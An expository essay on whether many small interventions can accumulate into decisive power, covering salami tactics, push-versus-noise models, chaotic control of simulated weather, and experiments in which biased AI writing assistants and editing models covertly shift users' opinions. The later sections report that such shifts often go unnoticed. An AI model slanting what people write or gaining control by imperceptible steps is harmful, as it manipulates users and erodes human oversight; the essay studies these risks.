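# Can Many Small Interventions by One Actor Add Up to Decisive Power?

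## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

A shared system is one whose course affects many parties and which more than one of them can influence. Examples include markets, constitutions, public opinion and an economy that relies on artificial intelligence (AI). A system's trajectory is the course it takes over time. An actor could try to change the trajectory with one large act, such as a coup, but such an act is easy to see and the other parties usually fight it. The actor could instead make a long series of interventions, which are single acts that alter the system's state or its rules. Each has some effect, but a negligible one, meaning that it is too small to change the outcome alone or to provoke a response. The question is whether such a series can add up to a decisive change, one that settles which outcome occurs and that others cannot readily undo.

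Strategists and moral philosophers have discussed versions of this question for decades. Writers on AI raise it when they worry about gradual power concentration, in which a small group increases its control over collective decisions step by step, without one open seizure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a different process, in which the spread of AI reduces human influence. Nobody plans this loss, so it has no single actor behind it.

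The case for thinking that small steps can add up to decisive power rests on five premises:

1. Each step is too small to provoke a response. A step that alarms the other parties may be the last one the actor gets to take.
2. The effects last. If they fade, the actor spends later steps replacing earlier ones.
3. The steps point one way. Steps in mixed directions mostly undo one another.
4. Other actors do not cancel them, either by opposing the actor or by pursuing aims of their own that happen to pull the other way.
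5. The result is hard to reverse. Otherwise the actor has only a lead, which the next election or price war can take away.

These are claims about a particular system at a particular time, and a series can satisfy four of them and still come to nothing.

### Imperceptible effects

A series of steps can have a large effect even if no one could notice the difference made by any single step. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates this with an example. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand altruists each pour a pint of water into a cart, which shares the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred altruists have poured, no man could notice another thousandth. Yet the remaining nine hundred pints raise each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a full pint, which greatly relieves his thirst.

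Parfit traces the objection to the old paradox of the heap. It assumes that a pain cannot become better or worse unless the sufferer could notice the change, and that "at least as bad as" is transitive, so that it carries over from one comparison to the next. Thirst after 101 pints is then at least as bad as after 100, thirst after 102 at least as bad as after 101, and so on up to 1,000. This implies that a full pint relieves a man's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first, because he thinks a man can mind his pain slightly less without noticing it. Someone who rejects transitivity instead must still admit that acts which make nothing worse individually can make it much worse together. Either way, acts can have an effect even if nobody could notice the effect of any one of them.

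His Bad Old Days case has the same structure as a campaign by a single actor. A torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a perceptible difference to his victim, by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturer bears all the blame because he made every turn. The better-known sequel, the Harmless Torturers, raises a hard question about how to divide the blame, because each of a thousand torturers turns the switch once on each of a thousand victims.

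Effects of exactly zero do not add up, and Parfit has an example of this too. A latecomer adds a pint of water to a cart that is already full, and a pint runs down the drain. The men drink no more than before, and a million latecomers would not change this. An advertiser who keeps addressing people who are already convinced is in roughly the same position.

Some interventions each have a small chance of a large effect. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. If each of many components in many reactors carries such a risk every day, the engineers will soon have taken it a million times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then 63%. Similar arithmetic applies to an actor who can easily repeat an intervention that is unlikely to work on any one try.

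This shows that small effects can add up, but not that they do in a real system. Parfit rules out the main difficulties by stipulating that none of the water evaporates and nobody opens the tap.

### Salami tactics

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic strategic statement of the argument in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He begins with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, wades, and goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

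The child exploits the vagueness of the rule. Commitments between states are vague in the same way. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, so the commitment to defend the border applies only above some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. An intruder can start below it and claim an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the trespass becomes a precedent and the threshold rises. With each step, Schelling's intruder gains ground and gets the other side used to tolerating more. A blockade has some of the same advantage, because its harm builds slowly and there is no sudden attack to answer.

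The name is older than Schelling's account. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces it to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut his rivals off like slices of salami. Maass defines the tactic as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, which are changes an actor makes without its rival's consent, leaving the rival to accept or undo them. In his formal model, the rival accepts a change when it would lose more by retaliating than it could save in present and future influence. The tactic is most attractive when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, is unlikely to reverse the change, and has little fear of further losses, and when the actor needs few resources for the step and expects more gains to follow. Of these conditions, the five premises omit only the need for each step to take few resources, which a long series depends on.

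Maass also cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have won territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threat. That is good evidence that a single small step can work, but it doesn't show how often a series of them achieves a larger goal.

Schelling wrote that the tactic does not always work. He thought that the Soviet Union had kept pushing further in Cuba, apparently unaware that the United States would tolerate only so much, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. His suggested defence is a reputation for occasionally reacting when there is no need to. If an intruder cannot tell which small trespass will set off a large response, every trespass is risky.

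So whether others respond depends not only on the size of a step but largely on aggregation, which means judging a series of interventions together rather than one at a time. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models why others may not aggregate. An attacker faces two potential victims, each of whom would rather fight together than surrender, and rather surrender than fight alone. Only the attacker knows how much she would gain from each victim. If the second victim knew that she was next, she would join the fight, and the first victim, expecting help, would resist. The second victim stays out when the attack looks like a quarrel specific to the first, which in the model means that her estimated chance of being next is below some threshold.

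In the model, an attacker can benefit when attacking carries a larger loss, because the attack then suggests an unusual motive and looks less like the start of a campaign. In one worked example with a threshold of 0.6, the prospect of joint resistance deters every attacker when that loss is between 0.20 and 0.25 of the largest possible gain. Just above 0.25, the bystander can reasonably stay out, and the probability of a first attack jumps from zero to about 94%. These results concern idealised players and have no data behind them, and the slices are large to the people who lose them. But the results usefully widen the first premise to include steps that go unanswered because they seem to concern someone else.

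People may also welcome the steps. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes an organisation that lets software make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. Each stage brings a tangible gain and reduces the organisation's control so little that none stands out as the one to refuse.

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) provides some experimental evidence on whether people aggregate a series of small steps. The study presented 4,234 Americans with a hypothetical state governor who shared their party and policy positions. In some versions the governor violated democratic norms step by step, and respondents could vote at several points to remove him. Most eventually did. Governors whose violations grew milder lost support sooner than governors who committed the same violations in rising severity, and an irregular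 order seems to have protected a governor about as well as a rising one. In this setting, starting small therefore delayed the loss of support but did not prevent it. Real voters probably have a harder task than Yeung's respondents did, because nobody lays the steps side by side for them and they rarely have the option of a recall vote.

### Push against noise

Even if nobody responds, the actor still has to outweigh everything else that moves the system. The baseline for judging this is the course the system would have taken without the actor. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power by the same comparison in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the system's default dynamics as the baseline in its formal model.

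The simplest version needs one number, *x*, for the state of the system, which starts at zero. The push is the average effect per step of the actor's interventions in one direction, and here it is 0.01. Noise is the variation the system would show without the actor. At each step it adds a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, independent of what came before. A typical random movement is thus a hundred times the size of the push. Decay, the share of an earlier effect that is lost at each step, is *d*:

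*x*(next) = (1 − *d*) × *x*(now) + 0.01 + noise

With no decay, the push after *n* steps totals 0.01 × *n*. The random movements partly cancel, so the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of *n*.

| Steps | Total push, no decay | Noise spread, no decay | Total push, 5% decay | Noise spread, 5% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
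| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Without decay, the actor wins by taking enough steps. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the system is on the actor's side of zero is 54% after 100 steps, 84% after 10,000 and practically 100% after a million. At one step a day, 10,000 steps take 27 years, but an actor who can automate the steps can take them faster.

In the model, the argument also depends heavily on the actor pushing in a constant direction. If the actor picked the direction of each step at random, a million steps of 0.01 would typically leave the system about 10 away from where it would have been, compared with 10,000 if every step went the same way. Opposition has a smaller effect unless it is complete. A rival who pushes back half as hard raises the number of steps needed for the push to equal the noise from 10,000 to 40,000, while the push never equals the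 noise if the rival pushes back equally hard.

Decay is more damaging. At 5% per step, half of any effect is gone after 14 steps. The accumulated push stops growing at 0.2, where the 5% loss equals the new push of 0.01. Old noise fades as well, but its spread settles at about 3.2. The push is therefore one sixteenth of the noise spread after a hundred steps and still one sixteenth after a million, so continuing longer doesn't help the actor. To match the noise, the actor would need either steps sixteen times as large, which may no longer be negligible, or a system in which effects decay by only about 0.02% per step.

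Real noise is usually correlated from one step to the next, and baselines drift even without intervention. A slow trend of 0.01 per step can therefore hide an actor's push or be mistaken for one. The figures show how the quantities relate and are not estimates for any actual market or electorate.

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, discuss decay as the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the far future, grants that civilisation has been in constant flux so far. But it argues that this flux could end, just as a roulette ball moves wildly until it settles in a slot, because future technology, such as institutions enforced by advanced AI, could remove much of what has made past effects fade. Since this argument is about the future, decay in today's systems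 still has to be measured case by case, and I expect it to differ enormously between a social media feed and a constitution.

### Amplification and ratchets

An actor has two ways past the limit that decay sets. One is amplification, a process inside the system that makes an effect larger than the intervention that caused it. If 5% of an effect fades at each step but the system adds 5% back, the two offset each other, and small interventions can again keep accumulating over time. If the system adds back more than it loses, the effects of early interventions grow.

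*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* gives the example of a service that collects more data as it handles more tasks. The data improve the service, which brings it more tasks. Similarly, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeating an answer can change how credible it seems, so the tenth repetition may not have the same effect as the first.

The outcome can depend on how strong the feedback is. The political scientist James Fearon modelled two states dividing territory over many periods. In each period, one state imposes a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory each state holds in one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next. If small gains shift those odds a great deal, the weaker state ends up with nothing or almost nothing. If they shift the odds only a little, the two states reach a stable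 division.

However, a system that amplifies every movement amplifies random noise along with the actor's push. An early accident then grows as readily as an early success, and the system may end up at an extreme determined mostly by chance. To benefit reliably, the actor needs a process that favours its own gains, such as one in which each gain lets it push harder.

A ratchet is a mechanism that keeps a gain in place after the intervention stops. Maass's faits accomplis often contain one. Once a state has built a fortification on disputed ground, the former defender has to start the fight to restore the old situation. A ratchet also changes the arithmetic, because it lets the actor keep gains that came from luck. In the model with 5% decay, noise alone carries the system far from zero quite often, and in about one step in six the system stands 3.2 or more on the actor's side. An actor who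 is ready to fix the state at such a moment holds sixteen times what steady pushing would have brought, without having to overpower the noise.

An actor can hold a gain for a while without holding it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Forethought borrows a test from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature of society locked in when its long-run form was notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. By that test, accumulated gains that a new government can quickly reverse have locked in very little.

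### What to ask of a case

Applying the premises and the model to an actual series of interventions requires answering factual questions about each step. How large was it compared with the system's ordinary variation? Did its effect last because of slow decay, amplification or a ratchet? Who opposed it, and how strongly? Who could see it, and could anyone see the steps together? Was it reversed?

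## Steering simulated weather with small pushes

Weather is the standard example of a system in which small causes can have large effects, and researchers have used simplified simulations of it to test whether anyone could exploit this deliberately. In the simplest simulations, a controller with imperfect observations can use small pushes to determine which of two states the system stays in. The evidence that this would work in anything like the real atmosphere is much weaker.

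### Lorenz's three equations

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of convection, the circulation of a layer of fluid heated from below. It has three variables. The first, *x*, is the speed of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. The second, *y*, is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *z* measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. With the usual constants, they change over time as follows:

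d*x*/d*t* = 10 (*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x* (28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *x* *y* − (8/3) *z*

If we plot the three values as a point in space, the point loops around one centre, crosses over, loops around a second centre, and crosses back, without ever repeating its path exactly. The shape it traces, called the attractor, has two lobes that look like a butterfly's wings. The value of *x* is positive in one lobe and negative in the other, so the circulation reverses when the point changes lobes. The number of loops between crossings looks random, but the equations determine it completely.

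Two runs that start from nearly the same state soon diverge. On average the gap between them roughly doubles with each loop, so a gap of a thousandth of the attractor's width grows to the full width in about ten loops. This sensitivity to initial conditions, or the butterfly effect, makes forecasting hard, because halving the measurement error lets forecasters predict only about one loop further ahead. A deliberate push can grow in the same way.

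### The control experiment

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used this growth to keep the system in one lobe. They ran Lorenz's equations on a computer as a stand-in for nature. A separate control program received only noisy readings of this "nature", which it could push slightly. Each run lasted 8,000 time steps, and one loop takes about 75 steps. The program worked in a cycle:

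1. It takes a noisy reading every eighth step and updates its estimate of the current state.
2. It runs three forecasts from slightly different starting points, each about four loops ahead.
3. If none of the forecasts changes lobe, it waits for the next reading.
4. If at least one does, it compares a forecast that changes lobe with one that stays. The difference between them sets the direction of a small push, which it applies at each of the next seven steps.
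5. It takes a new reading and starts again.

Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each setting and counted a run as a success only if the system never left its lobe. Without control, the system moves about 0.96 units per step.

| Size of each push | Share of normal movement per step | Successes out of 40, all variables observed | Successes out of 40, only *x* observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 2 | 0 |
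| 0.03 | 3% | 39 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 39 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 33 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 33 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 21 | 36 |

The controller steered the system with pushes of 0.03, even though its estimate of the state was typically off by 0.32, more than ten times the size of a push, and the readings had a standard error of about 1.4. Pushes of 0.02 almost always failed, and pushes larger than 0.03 also did worse. The controller did no worse when it had readings of only *x*, perhaps because its forecasts then varied more and so showed a crossing more often.

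The experiment also bears on whether negligible steps add up. Many pushes looked useless on their own because they failed to prevent the crossing they were aimed at. Miyoshi and Sun reran the experiment without these failed pushes. For pushes of 0.2 or less, the success rate dropped markedly, so the apparent failures had contributed to control. For pushes above 0.2, leaving out the failures and false alarms improved control instead.

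In the first section's additive model of push and noise, the steps had to keep the same direction. Here the direction of the pushes changes with each forecast, and only the goal stays the same. Random pushes were ineffective. Amplification magnifies accidents as readily as successes, but the controller keeps monitoring the simulation and corrects accidents before they grow.

However, the pushes change the system's state but not its equations, so the crossings resume once the controller stops. The control is therefore decisive only when something permanent happens in the meantime, such as a storm reaching land.

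### Weather Jiu-Jitsu

A three-variable model is much simpler than the atmosphere. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) uses small pushes to avoid extreme values in a larger model, again with partial and imperfect observations. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) proposes redirecting real storms, freezes and floods with small disturbances made several days ahead.

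Researchers tested small pushes on three past weather events in Aurora, an AI forecasting model. In each test they changed the temperature and humidity once, at two or three sites, to imitate cloud seeding. In the simulations, these changes moved the track of Hurricane Sandy (2012) by about 322 km, warmed the coldest part of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10°C, and cut the moisture carried by a 2022 atmospheric river, a long band of wet air, by about 5%.

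The essay's abstract says that the control used less than 2% of the system's energy, but this figure comes from earlier work on toy models. In Lorenz's three-equation model the share was below 0.03%, and in a later Lorenz model of the jet stream it was below 2% for most of the simulation. The disturbances in Aurora were not small by everyday standards, since they warmed the air at the seeded sites by roughly 7 to 10°C.

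*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, varied the size and placement of the seeding for Sandy. Its main test seeded three circles, each 300 km in radius, and assumed that seeding turned 60% of the water vapour in sufficiently humid air to ice.

| Simulated seeding | Shift in Sandy's track after seven days |
|---|---|
| Chosen sites, 300 km radius, 60% frozen | 361 km |
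| Random sites, otherwise the same (average of five draws) | 98 km |
| Chosen sites, 300 km radius, 30% frozen | 121 km |
| Chosen sites, 300 km radius, 10% frozen | 9 km |
| Chosen sites, 100 km radius, 60% frozen | 18 km |
| Chosen sites, 10 km radius, 60% frozen | 0 km |

The 10% case is the closest to what cloud seeding can do today, and in it the storm moved by 9 km. But even that case assumes a much larger area than real operations, which cover 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. One circle of 300 km radius covers about 280,000.

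The large shifts came from a fork in the storm's path. After five days, the seeded storm was only 36 km from where it would otherwise have been. It then reached a region where a trough of low pressure either pulls a storm west towards New Jersey or lets it move out to sea. The 36 km difference was enough to send the storm down the other path, and two days later the gap had grown tenfold. Smaller disturbances hadn't moved the storm far enough by the fifth day to change which path it took, so they had almost no effect.

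These tests show that a simulated storm is sensitive to a disturbance, but not that anyone can steer it. The researchers measured how far Sandy moved and did not try to send it to a chosen place. Huang told Gizmodo, in *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, that a working system would have to keep steering the storm towards open ocean and correct its course at each step. Nobody has tested such repeated corrections on Sandy in Aurora or on a real storm. Aurora's training data also covers the period when Sandy occurred.

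Another weakness of Aurora as a test bed is that its errors spread in ways inconsistent with the butterfly effect, as do those of a similar model, Pangu-Weather, according to experiments cited in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. In the AI models they studied, tiny disturbances grow slowly and at a rate that does not depend on their size, whereas in physics-based models the tiniest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two.

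The two types of model respond similarly to large disturbances, which somewhat supports the Sandy result. But Aurora poorly predicts the effect of a tiny push. The real atmosphere would amplify the push faster, along with every other small disturbance nearby, so the actor would lose track of its effect sooner. Aurora may therefore make storms look easier to steer than they are.

### Does chaos limit a capable actor?

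Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argue that chaos would limit even a very capable AI. Errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, and no amount of intelligence can remove the error entirely. They add that if parts of human behaviour are also chaotic, even a superintelligence would find it harder to keep precise, long-term control over a person.

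Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing between three disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after twelve bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That exceeds the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well.

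He also admits that expert players do consistently well. They catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the disks. The essayist Gwern took up this point in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. An expert can keep scoring without predicting a thirteenth bounce, so limits on prediction need not limit performance. Gwern argues that fast control can make up for poor forecasts and weak pushes, as it does in fusion reactors, where it holds a plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds.

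Miyoshi and Sun's experiment mostly supports Gwern. Their controller forecast four loops ahead and kept the system on one side of the attractor for more than a hundred loops. Like an expert pinball player, it did this by moving the system towards more stable regions. But reacting quickly did not completely replace forecasting. The controller took about nine readings per loop, yet it rarely succeeded when its forecasts covered less than two and a half loops, because it had to predict a crossing early enough for a small push to grow.

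The ceiling still applies to an actor who wants a particular result on a particular date and can push only once. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, told Gizmodo that a weaker push needs more days to grow, and that the outcome becomes less predictable the longer it grows. Heninger and Johnson are therefore right about long-range plans, but an actor who can keep making corrections needs such plans much less.

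John D. Cook's *The other butterfly effect* objects instead that a butterfly's wingbeat usually has no effect. It says that sensitive systems are sensitive only in particular ways and at particular times, and that a raging bull may have little more long-term effect than a butterfly. This goes too far if taken literally, since almost any push to a chaotic system eventually alters the details. But it holds up well as a claim about useful effects. Random pushes failed in the Lorenz model, the biggest pushes did worse than small ones, and random seeding moved Sandy about a quarter as far as targeted seeding.

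Cook concludes that changing a system's structure may work better than adjusting its inputs. This is good advice for an actor who wants a lasting result. A controller in the Lorenz model has to keep pushing forever, but an actor who can rewrite the rules of a market or legislature may be able to stop intervening.

### What the control depends on

The controller in the Lorenz experiment had a perfect model, because it forecast with the same equations that drove "nature". No one has a perfect model of the atmosphere, and finding the right push is hard even with a good one. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), an earlier paper by the Weather Jiu-Jitsu researchers, says that computing the best time, place and size of a push in a full atmospheric model is impractical.

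The researchers' shortcut is to look for places where nearby parcels of air separate fastest. It worked for Sandy in the Caribbean but not in the Pacific, where pushes at the sites chosen this way moved the storm by 100 km, less than the 168 km average for a 25-point grid. The researchers had to try the whole grid to find a line of longitude from which they could move the storm by more than 500 km.

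The actor has to observe the weather often enough to catch an error while it is still small enough for the available push to correct. In the Lorenz model, though, results were similar when readings came every 25 steps instead of every eight. The actor also has to be able to intervene at the right time. In one test, seeding in the Pacific four days into Sandy's seven-day forecast did not shift the storm at all.

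All of these simulations leave out a rival. *Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025) adds one to a simple chaotic system that tends to escape a certain region without intervention. One player tries to keep the system in the region forever, while the other needs to force it out only once. In one version, the first player can push more than twice as hard as the second, with limits of 0.038 and 0.016, but still loses from some starting points. The outcome also depends on which player sees the other's move before pushing. If both push at the same time, there are starting points from which neither can guarantee a win.

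Control is sometimes possible despite a rival. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (2015) studies controllers weaker than the disturbances acting on them. They cannot hold a system to a chosen path, but under some conditions they can keep it away from extremes. The paper cites a simulated ecosystem in which this method prevented an extinction even when the disturbance was directed at causing one. So an actor with modest aims can tolerate some opposition, provided it knows the system well and starts from a favourable position.

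### Proving that someone moved a storm

Sandy's altered track in the Aurora test still passed dangerously close to Nantucket and Cape Cod. Emanuel told Gizmodo there would be lawsuits if seeding spared New Jersey and wrecked Nantucket, but the islanders would struggle to win them.

Investigators would have to show where the storm would have gone without the seeding, and they cannot rerun the weather to find out. A forecast made before the seeding would not be enough, because a forecast a week ahead can easily be wrong by as much as the seeding moved the storm. Investigators also could not trace the effect from the seeded sites to the storm. Huang and colleagues note that a 2017 field experiment used radar, aircraft probes and chemical tracers to tie snowfall directly to seeding, but that effect was local. In the Sandy test, the seeded sites lay around Central America, and five days later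 the difference in high-altitude wind speed was still below 0.02 metres per second, far too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error.

The best substitute is the method Huang and colleagues propose for judging their own interventions, which is to run many simulations with the seeding and many without it, then compare the results. Suppose the storm hits Nantucket in 10% of the runs without seeding and 40% of the runs with it. This would be good evidence that the seeding raised the risk, but on the simplest reading, one in four of the hits after seeding would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell whether the real storm was one of them. If the simulations came from an AI model that lacks the butterfly effect, they might also make the storm's natural course look more certain than it was.

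The most useful evidence would probably be in the operator's own files, because the operator has to forecast what will happen if it does nothing. The victims would need to know that someone had seeded the clouds before they could get that forecast, and the operator could then reply that the forecast was wrong.

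## AI tools that rewrite and explain people's posts

Some online platforms offer AI tools that change what their users write or read. For more than two years LinkedIn had a button that rewrote a user's draft post, and X has a button that explains other people's posts. If such a tool slightly favors one side of a political question, it changes each message only a little, but it may handle millions of them. The effect of this bias is easier to study than the effect of cloud seeding, because researchers can give a biased tool to some people and withhold it from others. They have done this with individual writers, but the evidence about whole populations still comes from simulations.

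### Effects on the writer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For some participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad.

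People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to write sentences arguing its side. They also leaned toward its view in a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant praised social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two versions of the assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggested text, so they had not simply accepted whatever appeared on the screen.

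*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, several members of the same team and a new colleague. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions in favour of testing from an AI assistant, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of the assistant's words, but their attitudes shifted too.

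The second experiment recorded the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it could measure how much each person's attitude changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group did not.

Most participants in these studies did not notice the bias. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed with it. In the 2026 experiments, most people called the assistant reasonable and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but their attitudes shifted as much as those of participants who weren't told.

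All of this evidence comes from one short writing task, followed soon after by a survey. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether it grows with repeated use. The nearest evidence on repetition comes from a perceptual task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people made a series of judgements alongside an AI biased towards answering "more sad", and their own bias rose from 50.5% in the first block of trials to 55.28% in the last. However, they believed that the AI was another person, and a quick judgement about sadness is very different from an opinion on the death penalty.

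### Rewriting that changes the message

The researchers in those experiments deliberately biased the assistants. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary models shift opinions without being told to. They gave nine language models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning.

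The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts in favour, did the same for texts against, and scored each new text by which average it resembled more. They repeated this with five embedding models and gave the more accurate ones more weight in the final score. The combined method put about 87% of the human-written posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the new text's score minus the original's.

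Nearly all the models shifted opinions on nearly all the topics, mostly in the same direction. When improving posts, Gemma-3-12b, a fairly small Google model, made them more favourable to five of the six topics in that part of the test, including feminism and abortion, and less favourable to atheism. A model's lean when editing correlated only loosely (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. For instance, the models spoke well of atheism when asked about it but tended to make posts less favourable to it. Asking a model for its opinions could therefore fail to reveal how it slants the posts it edits.

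The main analysis covers only edits that stayed on the writer's side, because few people would publish a post that contradicts them. But the models also produced many edits that changed sides, and mostly in the direction of their usual lean:

| Topic | Gemma-3-12b, for to against | Gemma-3-12b, against to for | GPT-5.6-luna, for to against | GPT-5.6-luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
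| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

In one case, a user mocked the alarm over cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model missed the sarcasm and returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice and the need for action.

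Some of the measured bias may be a change of tone. One supporter of Hillary Clinton joked that she should stop emailing him. His post scored 0.72 and the edited version, which was warmer, scored 0.98, although a human reader might think both expressed the same opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest repeating the work with human participants, partly because their scoring method makes mistakes.

### From one post to a network

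A small bias in each post could fade as people talk to one another, or it could build up. To find out which, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and everyone updates it in rounds:

*x*ᵢ(next) = λᵢ × *x*ᵢ(start) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ × *f*(*x*ⱼ(now))

- *x*ᵢ(start) is the opinion that person *i* held at the beginning, before any discussion.
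- λᵢ is that person's stubbornness, the weight they keep giving to this first opinion. At 1 they would never change their mind, and at 0 they would have no opinion of their own to return to.
- *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*. The shares add up to 1.
- *f* is the AI tool's edit. It turns the opinion that person *j* holds into the one that readers see. Without a tool, the two are the same.

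In the simplest version, the edit mixes the writer's opinion with a fixed one:

*f*(*x*) = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × ν

Here *m* is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing, and ν is the tool's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. If *m* is 0.95 and ν is 0.8, readers see an opinion of 0.5 as 0.515 and an opinion of 0.9 as 0.895. The tool has the same effect as an extra acquaintance who never changes their mind and whom everybody listens to a little.

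The one-off bias is the average change that the tool would make to people's starting opinions if nobody influenced anybody else. It equals (1 − *m*) × (ν − average starting opinion). Tsirtsis and colleagues prove how much larger or smaller the final shift is for a simple kind of network. Everyone in it uses the tool and is equally stubborn, and each person has as much influence as any other:

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × one-off bias

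Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5 and the tool is the one just described. The one-off bias is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. With a stubbornness of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 3.33, so the average opinion eventually rises by 3.33 × 0.015 = 0.05, to 0.55. The shift exceeds the one-off bias because people influenced by the edited posts then write posts that start a little higher, and the tool raises those too.

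The shift also levels off. The average is 0.512 after one round, 0.537 after five and 0.547 after ten, and it never passes 0.55. In each round people partly return to their first opinions, which works like decay in the first section's model. How far the average gets depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness | Final shift divided by one-off bias | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 0.646 |
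| 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.550 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.514 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.504 |

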